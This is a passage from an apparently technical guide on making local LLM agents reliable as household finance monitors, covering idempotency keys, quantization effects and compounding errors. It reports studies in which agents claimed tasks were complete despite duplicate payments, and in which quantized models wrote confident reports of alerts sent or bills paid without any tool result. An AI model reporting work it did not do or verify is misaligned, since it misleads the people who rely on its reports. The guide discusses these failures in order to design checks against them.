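Chen and colleagues allowed 30 turns per task, Otani and colleagues 30 tool calls, and Gumaan six steps, but none tested which limit works best. For a run that normally takes ten calls, 20 is a reasonable starting point. Ten unnecessary calls with 500 tokens of reasoning each would add only about five minutes on Willison's laptop. But if those calls use up the limit before the model has checked the water bill, the harness should send the household a message such as "Run stopped after 20 calls; bills not checked."

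Ending the run at the first repeat would be too strict, because models often recover. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. A harness that counts only consecutive repeats would miss a model that keeps alternating between reading the statement and reading the budget. The household's harness should therefore count all repeats in a run.

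### When a repeat costs money

Repeating a query wastes time, but repeating a change to the outside world can do real damage. Some changes are harmless to repeat, such as filing the same supermarket payment under "groceries" twice, which leaves the ledger as it was after the first time. Programmers call such an operation idempotent. Adding a ledger entry is not idempotent. If the model adds the $75.50 supermarket payment twice, the grocery total rises from $412.00 to $487.50, and the monitor reports that the household is over budget when it isn't. If the model pays the water bill twice, the second payment takes real money out of the household's account.

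The definition of a looping action doesn't cover the double payment, because the second transfer returns a different result: a new confirmation number. A detector that compares results therefore misses the repeat. For payments and new ledger entries, the harness has to compare the requests before it carries them out.

A model can pay a bill twice without being stuck in a loop. Suppose the household has allowed its monitor to pay bills, and the harness sends the water payment but the request times out. The payment may have failed, it may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the harness, or the bank may still be processing it. Checking the account for the payment doesn't always show which of these happened. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that an empty result is consistent with all three, because a completed payment may not be visible yet.

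*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how often agents duplicate an action when faults are deliberately inserted, using nine hosted models and six simulated services, including billing, email and a database. When a request had succeeded but its reply was lost, six leading models duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models did so in 18%. The study didn't include small local models, but the gap between stronger and weaker models suggests that they would duplicate requests more often than the leading models. The tasks also told the models to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could have shown whether the request had succeeded.

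When the first request was still in progress, even the leading models duplicated it in 56% of cases. They checked, found nothing and sent it again, and then both requests went through. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this, because a check returns the same evidence whether the payment has failed or is merely slow. The agent has to resend a failed payment to get the bill paid, so it also resends a slow one and pays twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known maximum.

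Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout without telling the model. In Li's tests, this lowered the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%. It is better for the harness to check whether the first request went through before sending another. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) found in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that this reduced duplicates in every setting they tested. The check made little difference to the strongest models in Li's study, which already checked by themselves, and it can't detect a payment that is still on its way.

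### Unique request keys

A more reliable solution is to give every intended payment a unique request key, also called an idempotency key. The harness creates and saves a key such as "water-bill-2026-11" before the first attempt, then sends it with each request for that payment. The payment service stores the key. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original confirmation instead of paying again. The harness can therefore resend the request until it gets a reply, without causing a second payment.

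Li measured the difference with four of the hosted models, first with keys available for only a few actions and then for every action that could cause a duplicate:

| What happened to the first request | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It was still in progress after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
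| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from models that misused the keys. In 432 cases, a model resent a slow request with its original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of second attempts caused a duplicate. In two cases, a model made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate.

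The harness, not the model, should therefore create the keys, and it should resend the saved request instead of asking the model to write it again. Wang and colleagues note that a model may word the second request differently, so a key derived from the first no longer matches. The same thing can happen after a crash, when an agent restored from an earlier saved state sends a payment that has already gone through.

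A key has to identify the intended payment, not just the amount and the payee. A key made from "train, $26.00, 14 November" would block the second of the household's two identical train tickets. The ledger also needs protection against duplicate entries. If the bank's feed gives every transaction an ID, the database can reject a second entry with the same ID. If an export file has no IDs, the harness can number identical transactions within each day, so that the second ticket gets its own entry and importing the file again adds nothing.

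Some payment services don't accept keys, so the harness should send them each payment only once and ask the user to check any that time out. In Li's tests, the leading models caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check an action (13%) than when they could look it up (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human operator. Household bills are also rarely too urgent to wait for the next day's bank data.

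The harness needs a separate query that looks for two payments toward the same bill. The agent's own report won't reliably reveal a double payment. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, Li's agents reported that they had completed the task. Comparing the ledger with the bank's balance won't reveal it either, because both payments are real and appear in the ledger.

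## What quantization does to an agent

A household rarely runs a model exactly as its developer released it. The original usually stores each weight in 16 bits, while a version that fits on a home computer often uses about 4. Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, so error rates that researchers measured on the original model may not apply to the smaller version.

### Rounding the weights

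Many home users download files in the GGUF format for llama.cpp, a popular program for running local models. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how these files store weights. The software divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and stores one scale for each block and a small whole number, or code, for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives an approximation of the original weight.

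Four bits allow 16 different codes, but three bits allow only 8. In this simplified block of four weights, the scale is 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.23 at 3 bits:

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored weight | 3-bit code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.47 |
| −0.17 | −2 | −0.20 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | −3 | −0.70 |

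Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between neighboring values. The variance of the rounding error is about one-twelfth of the square of that gap, so it grows about fourfold. Using smaller blocks reduces the error because an unusually large weight then increases the scale for fewer other weights, but it requires more scales.

The memory for the weights follows from the number of parameters:

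memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs 27 × 16 / 8 = 54 GB at 16 bits. Unsloth lists somewhat higher requirements for Qwen3.8-27B:

| Bits per weight | Calculated memory | Unsloth's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 56 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 31 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17–19 GB |
| 3 | 10.1 GB | 13–16 GB |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 11–13 GB |

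Part of the difference comes from storing the scales. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. Most files also keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. A 4-bit version still fits comfortably on a 24 GB card with the context window added, but a 3-bit version leaves little or no room for the household's ledger on a 16 GB card.

Kurt tested 13 quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary benchmarks. The results below are for grade-school math problems and for following instructions. The bits per weight come from the file sizes:

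| File | Actual bits per weight | Math | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2% | 77.2% |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3% | 73.9% |

The number after the "Q" in a file's name is nominal, and a file called 3-bit can use 4 bits per weight. The 4-bit file did about as well as the original model, and Kurt warns that small gains over the original are probably noise. The math scores of the three 3-bit files differ by almost six points, so bit width alone is a poor guide to quality at that level.

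### A flat score with twice the errors

These benchmarks require a single answer, whereas an agent makes a series of tool calls and can recover from mistakes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested quantized agents on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. A second model plays the customer, and the agent resolves the request by talking to the customer and using tools to read and change records.

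The benchmark has 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In telecom, the customer also has tools, such as a speed test on their phone. The agent can ask the customer to use these tools but can't use them itself. A conversation ends in failure after ten failed tool calls.

Jang and colleagues ran each task four times at 16, 8 and 4 bits, which gave 456 conversations per model and precision in each domain. They set the agent's temperature to zero and kept the customer's model at 16 bits throughout. These are the telecom results:

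| Model | Tasks solved, 16 bits | Tasks solved, 4 bits | Calls to unavailable tools, 16 bits | Calls to unavailable tools, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | <0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

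The share of solved tasks did not change significantly in telecom or retail. But Gemma-4-31B called unavailable tools in 38.3% of its tool calls at 4 bits, up from 19.5%. At 8 bits the rate was 17.0%, so the increase occurred between 8 and 4 bits. Qwen3.5-27B had a much smaller but statistically significant increase, and the Qwen3.6 models hardly changed.

Quantizing Gemma-4-31B from 16 bits to 4 made it repeat its existing mistakes more often but added almost no new ones. Of the 1,646 calls it made to unavailable tools at 4 bits, only 3 used a name it hadn't already misused at 16 bits. Nearly all the names belonged to real tools on the customer's phone. The model tried to operate the phone itself when it should have asked the customer to do it.

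Jang and colleagues attribute this to how close the decision was. Suppose a finance monitor's model is choosing between an available tool, "search_ledger", and an unavailable one, "pay_bill". If "search_ledger" leads by 5 points in the model's internal scores, a rounding error of half a point doesn't change the choice. If it leads by 0.2 points, the same error can make "pay_bill" the top choice. Close decisions like this are also the ones the original model sometimes gets wrong.

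The researchers didn't record these internal scores, so the evidence for the explanation is indirect. Quantization also doesn't always do much damage to a model with a high error rate at 16 bits. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had nearly the same initial error rate as Gemma-4-31B, but its rate rose by less than four points. The Gemma and Qwen models were quantized with different 4-bit methods, which might account for some of the contrast between them.

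### How ten allowed errors hid the damage

Gemma-4-31B averaged 1.45 failed calls per conversation at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits. In conversations with at least one failed call, it solved the task 55% of the time at either precision. Each conversation allowed ten failures, which usually left the model enough attempts to finish, but the number of conversations that reached the limit rose from 5 at 16 bits to 46 at 4 bits.

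Jang and colleagues then recalculated the results with lower limits on failed calls, counting a conversation as solved only if it stayed within the limit. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points with ten failed calls allowed to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. Tightening the limit from ten to two lowered the 16-bit version's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit version's by about 25.

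The gap hardly widened for any other model, which supports the explanation that the allowance was hiding extra errors. But only one model had a large increase in errors, and the researchers calculated the effect from existing conversations without rerunning the tasks.

A household could easily miss the same damage. If a tool call fails at 2 a.m. and the model gets the information another way, the morning report looks normal. At Gemma-4-31B's telecom rates, a run of ten calls would have about two failures at 16 bits and four at 4 bits. The household's model should fail less often, since it has no customer's phone to confuse with its own tools. But instructions that mention paying bills in the bank's app could lead it to call a payment tool that doesn't exist.

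Extra failures matter most when the monitor has few attempts. A harness that ends the run after two failed calls is as strict as the tightest limit in the study, and under a limit of 20 calls, each failed call leaves one fewer for checking bills. The harness should therefore count failed calls by type and log a line such as "14 calls, 4 failed" for each run. The household can then see if the average number of failures doubles after it switches to a smaller model file, even if the reports look the same.

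The harness can also prevent this error by allowing only names from its tool list. Jang and colleagues tested a less strict approach, in which the harness intercepted a faulty call, returned the error with the list of available tools, and let the model try again up to three times. For the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B, calls to unavailable tools fell from 1,646 to 82, and the share of solved tasks rose from 65.4% to 71.3%. The other models they tried it on didn't improve significantly.

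The list may be an important part of the message. In one conversation without this repair step, the 4-bit model received a plain "not found" error and called the same missing tool ten times in a row.

### Similar scores, different behavior

Quantization can also change whether a model uses its tools at all. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models a tool for running their programs and tested them three times on each of 115 competition problems. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in two kinds of 4-bit versions compared with the originals, though the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder fell by about three points with both.

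At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it. One 4-bit version solved nearly as many in total, 25, but depended on running code for all of them. By contrast, the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small made valid tool calls less often after quantization, on 1.2% of problems in one 4-bit version compared with 8.7% at 16 bits.

For a finance monitor, a change like Devstral's would be more dangerous. If the model stops querying the ledger but still writes a confident report, the household gets invented figures even though no call failed. The harness should therefore count errors and also check that every report is based on the required queries.

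### Where performance collapses

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested much heavier quantization on three small models for Polish. The 67 tasks mostly combined a request in Polish with tool descriptions in English, and the models had to look up weather, convert temperatures and send alerts. Most tasks needed no more than six tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed:

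| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 44.8% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 19.4% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models' performance collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit files, although the models differed widely in ability. Prejzner recommends never running them below 3 bits for agentic work. Bielik 11B also did worse at 4 bits than at 3, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for repeated prompts and multiple comparisons.

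The models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, Bielik 11B answered without calling a tool in 37 of its 64 failures. In all but one of those, it gave a temperature or forecast, or reported that an alert had been sent, with no basis in any tool result. A finance monitor with this fault could write "The water bill has been paid" without opening the ledger. Bielik-Minitron 7B usually failed only after several steps.

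A 3-bit model can fail on longer work, however. In *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 97.7% for the original. But it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software projects that take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average.

Kim compared several files, using DeepSWE results published by Unsloth:

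| File | Actual bits per weight | Tasks solved relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 93% |
| EXL3, labelled 3.00 | 3.77 | 77% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | 3.50 | 88% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 63% |
| EXL3, labelled 2.20 | 2.91 | 24% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 72% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 32% |

Part of the apparent conflict with the Polish study comes from the labels. Prejzner's 3-bit files use the Q3_K_M format, which used 4.0 bits per weight in Kurt's test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Kim's bit figures are based on the whole file, so the closest comparison is Unsloth's 3.80-bit file, which solved 93% as many tasks as the original. Both studies are consistent with serious damage starting somewhere below 4 actual bits per weight, at least with common methods.

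The length of the task also matters. Suppose quantization adds a 0.3% chance of an unrecoverable mistake to every tool call. Over five calls, the chance of success falls by 1.5%. Over 150 calls, it falls by 36%, about as much as in Kim's 3-bit example. The household's nightly run of ten calls would fail an extra 3% of the time, or about one night a month. This assumes that every call carries the same independent risk, which may not hold in real tasks.

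AIME problems also require long reasoning, so length may not be the whole explanation. The original model solved nearly all of them, which suggests it had ability to spare. Kim also points out that many low-bit methods use short web passages for calibration. Calibration means running sample text through a model to find which rounding errors matter most, and web text contains few of the decisions an agent makes between tool calls.

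### Calibrating on an agent's own work

Kim's method, NariQ, calibrates on recorded agent sessions instead. It compares the probabilities that the original and quantized models give to each possible next token. The objective is to minimize

L = average of KL(p_original ‖ p_quantized)

where p stands for the probabilities of the next token. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. NariQ takes the average only over tokens that the model wrote. In a finance monitor, the ledger rows returned by a query would still be in the context, but the loss would count only the model's own text, such as its next tool call.

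NariQ also varies the number of bits between parts of the model. It estimates how much damage each part's rounding errors cause, assumes that each extra bit cuts that damage to about a quarter, and looks for the combination of bit counts with the lowest total damage for a given file size. It then adjusts the scales using a mixture of agent sessions and general questions.

Kim tested the resulting versions of Qwen3.8-27B against the original:

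| Version | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 55.6 GB | 44 | 97.7% |
| NariQ, 3.0 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| NariQ, 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| NariQ, 2.0 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit files matched the original within the margin of error, so 3 bits isn't a general limit for language models. A household with a 12 GB card could load the 2.5-bit file and still have more than 3 GB left for the context window and other needs. But it would have to use Kim's own version of llama.cpp, which works best on one recent generation of NVIDIA cards.

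The results also depend heavily on the calibration text. An earlier 2.0-bit file, whose scales Kim adjusted using only coding sessions, scored 77.3% on AIME. Adding general questions raised the score to 86.0%. Kim's benchmarks cover software, mathematics, images and several languages, but not household bookkeeping, so a household can't assume that quantization will preserve accuracy equally well on its own task.

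### When the comparison changes direction

In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) found that whether an 8-bit model handles errors better than a 4-bit one depends on how they are tested. Hu tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 20 tasks that involved looking up orders and calculating prices. In each test, one tool call failed but would work if the model tried it again. Hu wrote five sets of instructions with different guidance on retrying and giving up.

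The 8-bit Qwen2.5 recovered from tool failures 50 percentage points less often than the 4-bit version with one set of instructions, and 35 points more often with another. Both comparisons used the same ten tasks, which both versions could complete when no tool failed.

For Llama, the scoring method alone could reverse the result. These figures are all for one set of instructions:

| Which attempts counted | Better version |
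|---|---|
| Tasks that each version had passed without a fault | 4-bit, by 17.5 points |
| Tasks that both versions had passed without a fault | Neither |
| All 20 tasks | 8-bit, by 28.3 points |
| All 20 tasks, accepting only a plain number as the answer | 4-bit, by 15.0 points |

The 8-bit version had passed 19 tasks without a fault and the 4-bit version only 10, so scoring each on its own tasks gave the 8-bit version more tasks to fail. The last reversal came from answers left as expressions, such as "200.0 * 0.5". Hu's harness normally calculated the result, but a strict harness would reject such answers. The 8-bit version wrote its answer this way in 30 of its 38 successful attempts, and the 4-bit version in 3 of 20.

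At 3 bits, the instructions mattered even more. Llama was tested on nine tasks that it could complete with every set of instructions when no tool failed. When tools did fail, it recovered from all of the faults with one set of instructions and none of them with another. In the failed attempts, it nearly always gave up too soon and reported the tool as unavailable. If the household's ledger were briefly locked during an import, a model like this could give up for the night. The harness can avoid the problem by retrying failed database queries itself.

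Hu's tests are small and cover one kind of task, so they don't show which precision is generally better. They do show that a household should test with its own instructions and harness, because even a harmless-looking change, such as rejecting "$450 − $412" where a number belongs, could change which file performs better.

### Choosing a file

For most households, a 4-bit version is the best starting point. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compared models of different sizes on trivia questions with altered wording. For a fixed amount of memory, 4-bit models were the most accurate, because the benefit of more parameters could outweigh the loss of precision. This favors a larger 4-bit model over a smaller 8-bit one, as long as enough memory remains for the context window.

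The choice is harder on a 16 GB card. A 12-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 12 GB by the formula above, while a 27-billion-parameter model at 3 bits needs about 10 GB, or 13 to 16 GB according to Unsloth's list. None of these studies compares the two on a short bookkeeping task, so the household should try both if they fit. An ordinary 2-bit file is a poor choice for an unattended monitor, and heavy quantization may also weaken a model's resistance to prompt injection.

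Published quality figures can help narrow the choice of quantized model, but they aren't enough to decide it. Download pages often list KL divergence, but *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that it didn't reliably predict how well quantized versions of the small Qwen3.5-2B worked as coding agents. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an 8-bit and a 5-bit version solved more tasks than the 16-bit version in the same format. The 16-bit version also ran out of time much more often, which may explain part of the difference.

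A file's name doesn't identify it reliably either. In March, Unsloth told users to download several Qwen3.5 models again because it had changed its quantization method. It had also corrected the chat template, which arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads, and reported better tool calling as a result. Two households with the same model at the same bit width could therefore have monitors that behave differently.

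The household should test the exact file that will run every night, with the same instructions, harness and settings. It should also save that file and its checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if the file does. A new download needs a new test, even if it has the same name.

One test run isn't enough at a temperature above zero. Prejzner ran the 8-bit Bielik 11B three times at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the random seed, and it passed 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks. The 3-bit version passed 13, 43 and 51. A household that tried each version once could have picked either one, depending on the seed.

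## How errors add up over months of runs

A model that does well in a trial will still make occasional mistakes, and ten tool calls a night give it 3,650 chances a year. Suppose each call succeeds 99.5% of the time. If p is the chance that one call succeeds and n is the number of calls, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ:

| Period | Tool calls | Chance of no failed call |
|---|---|---|
| One night | 10 | 95% |
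| One week | 70 | 70% |
| One month | 300 | 22% |
| One year | 3,650 | about 1 in 90 million |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the model is right on 99.5% of calls, the household's chance of a perfect record falls to 50% after 138 calls, or about two weeks. At 99.9%, this takes 693 calls, or about ten weeks. Few people would notice the 0.4-point difference in a trial, but it makes the time to reach 50% five times as long.

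The formula assumes that every call has the same chance of success, that one failure doesn't affect the next, and that nothing corrects an error. It also doesn't measure harm. The household should expect about 1.5 failed calls a month, but a failed query does no damage if the model immediately repeats it correctly.

### Recovery and shared causes

Agents correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working in browsers and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share ranged from about a third to two thirds, depending on the model and the kind of task. None of the models was small. If the household's monitor also corrected half of its failed calls, its chance of a month without an uncorrected failure would rise from 22% to 47%. If the model and the harness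 together corrected 90%, the chance would be 86%.

To recover from an error, a model needs some sign that a step went wrong. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models that review their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. A wrong column name produces an error message, but a supermarket payment filed under "eating out" doesn't, so the household shouldn't expect a 52% recovery rate for its category errors.

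The monitor can also correct a mistake when it runs again the next night, but repeated runs help less if the same cause produces the mistake each time. Suppose it looks for the water payment on each of the five nights before the bill is due, with a 5% chance of a mistake each night. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a mistake on all five nights is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But if the model mistakes a payment to a similarly named company for the water payment, it will probably do so every night. Toles and colleagues found this kind of consistency in small models' answers about bank statements.

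Other causes, such as a new export format at the bank or an update to the model server, can affect every night that follows. For the same number of bad nights, shared causes make perfect months more common because the bad nights fall in fewer months. But the bad nights then come in a row, and a bill can fall due before the monitor works again.

### Errors that stay in the ledger

Starting each run with a fresh context clears the model's mistakes from the conversation, but not from the ledger. Suppose the model files 1% of the household's transactions under the wrong category, or 1.6 a month. After a year, the ledger has about 19 wrong entries. Now suppose each error concerns a payee the household pays every month, and the model copies its earlier guess each time, as it could with "NRTHSD 0442". An error from January then produces 12 wrong entries by December, one from February produces 11,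 and so on:

1.6 × (12 + 11 + … + 1) = 1.6 × 78 ≈ 125

That is an extreme case, because many payees appear only once, but it shows what reusing only user-confirmed categories can prevent.

A message confirming that a change was saved is little help, because the change may still be wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,350 runs in which agents filled in plans, such as a week of meals. The agents declared 1,074 of the plans finished, but 393 of those (37%) contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed saving.

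The researchers then froze 319 runs after such an error and had two hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue them. With a note that named the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% with a note that contained no information. The researchers also tried rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. A household would therefore do better to correct the ledger itself and leave a plain note about the correction, since editing only the model's notes could be worse than doing nothing.

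*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small model, a 4-bit version of Qwen3 8B run locally on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the next number in a running count, add two numbers, and say whether the record had appeared before. Reasoning was off, and the model's own answers stayed in its context. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to the count partway through, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. A reminder of the correct count before every message corrected the count within two steps in all 20.

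A single reminder was less dependable than one before every message. In a later test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. One reminder after the first mistake corrected the count for at least five steps in 8 of those 15 runs, but the model later lost count again in 4 of the 8. With a reminder before every message, the model made no counting errors despite the irrelevant text. The household's harness gives the same kind of reminder by adding the current balance and totals to the model's input every night.

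The model also got worse at recognizing duplicates. It wrongly called a new record a repeat in 1 of 3,860 cases in the first half of the ledger and in 39 of 3,740 in the second half. At the later rate, a household with 160 transactions a month would get one or two false warnings about duplicate charges each month, which is another reason to use a database query to find duplicates.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

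Benchmarks often give a model several attempts at a task, and there are two very different ways to score them. One counts the task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other requires all k to succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the formulas are:

- at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- success every time: pᵏ

| Success rate of one run | At least one of 3 | All 3 | All 30 |
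|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 85.7% | 21.5% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.7% | 97.0% |

A programmer can often use the more generous score, because tests show which of three attempts worked. A household usually has no such test and gets only one report a night, so it needs every run to succeed. This matters most when the monitor writes to the ledger, because a successful run the next night doesn't correct a wrong entry. The search for an unpaid bill is an exception, because one good night out of five is enough if the failures are independent.

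In practice, scores are much lower when a model must succeed every time than when one success is enough. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analyzed 22 leading models that each tried 108 office and software tasks three times. All three attempts succeeded in 12.5% of the combinations of model and task, and one or two succeeded in another 22.5%. The score is therefore 35% for at least one success and 12.5% for success every time.

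The results also show that repeated attempts are far from independent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the average success rate of about 24% would produce three successes in a row only 1.3% of the time. The actual figure was nearly ten times as high, because models tended to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. An average score across many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform on a household's own task.

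### Where long runs go wrong

Sinha and colleagues tested whether small models could keep following a simple procedure. The model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. With reasoning off, nearly all the models got the first turn right, and the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. But even for Qwen3 32B, the best of them, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

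Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong answers into a model's history, it made more errors on turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped.

Later work supports the main finding but narrows it. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance dropped by 10% to 42% after models saw one earlier mistake, and by 24% to 62% after five. Serval's model, however, counted for 400 steps without an error, even though it wasn't reasoning. The difference is probably the difficulty of each step, since adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers,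 also suggests that most agents are poor at noticing and undoing an early error, so the chance of a perfect run falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. These findings favor short runs that each start with a fresh context.

To study how runs drift off course, Lee identified the tools that most of the successful runs had used for each task, then compared successful and failed attempts by the same model. There was no clear difference in the first half of a run, but after that the failed attempts moved away from the usual tools. After one unusual call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest, at the three-quarter mark, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but didn't test this.

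Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things. Lee recorded which tools an agent used, while Wang and colleagues looked for the first wrong decision or belief. They had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and the median error entered 18% of the way through, which would be around the second call in a ten-call run. A monitor that misclassifies "NRTHSD" as a restaurant on its second call can still make all the usual calls and report the wrong grocery total.

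In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but the agents rarely acted on that evidence. Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. The agents usually made a new plan based on the same wrong assumption.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have reached each error:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
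|---|---|
| A separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Fixed rules for the task, set before the run | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual data before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

The agents weren't rerun with these safeguards, so the figures estimate how many failures the safeguards could have addressed, not how many they would have fixed. Returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, and a restart would have repeated it. A household would do better to compare the ledger with the bank's balance than to repeat a failed nightly run unchanged.

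### Model size and the simulated finance chief

Larger models usually stay reliable for longer. In Serval's ledger, Qwen3 14B and 32B made far fewer errors recognizing duplicates than Qwen3 8B. But size alone doesn't determine reliability, as a simulated finance job shows.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, in which a model manages a lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, the model can make up to 20 tool calls to check cash, read records or run forecasts. It then has to close the books, try to raise money, or do nothing. Closing the books produces accurate accounts but uses up the month's only action. The conversation starts afresh every month, so the model has to keep notes. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

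| Model | Parameters | Runs that survived all 132 months |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | not published | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 20% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 24 billion | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 671 billion | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | not published | 0% |

Two experienced finance professionals also took the test, and both survived. Qwen3.5-9B behaved more like them than the other models did. It closed the books about 35 times on average and built a cash reserve before the economy worsened. Qwen3.5-397B made many forecasts but never closed the books.

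The results come from about five runs per model, so 80% means four out of five. If Qwen3.5-9B and its 397-billion-parameter relative were equally good, a gap of four survivals to one or larger would still occur by chance about 20% of the time. The test also rewards raising money at the right moment, which a household monitor never does. It would be a mistake to choose a 9-billion-parameter model on this evidence, or to assume that a larger one will be more reliable.

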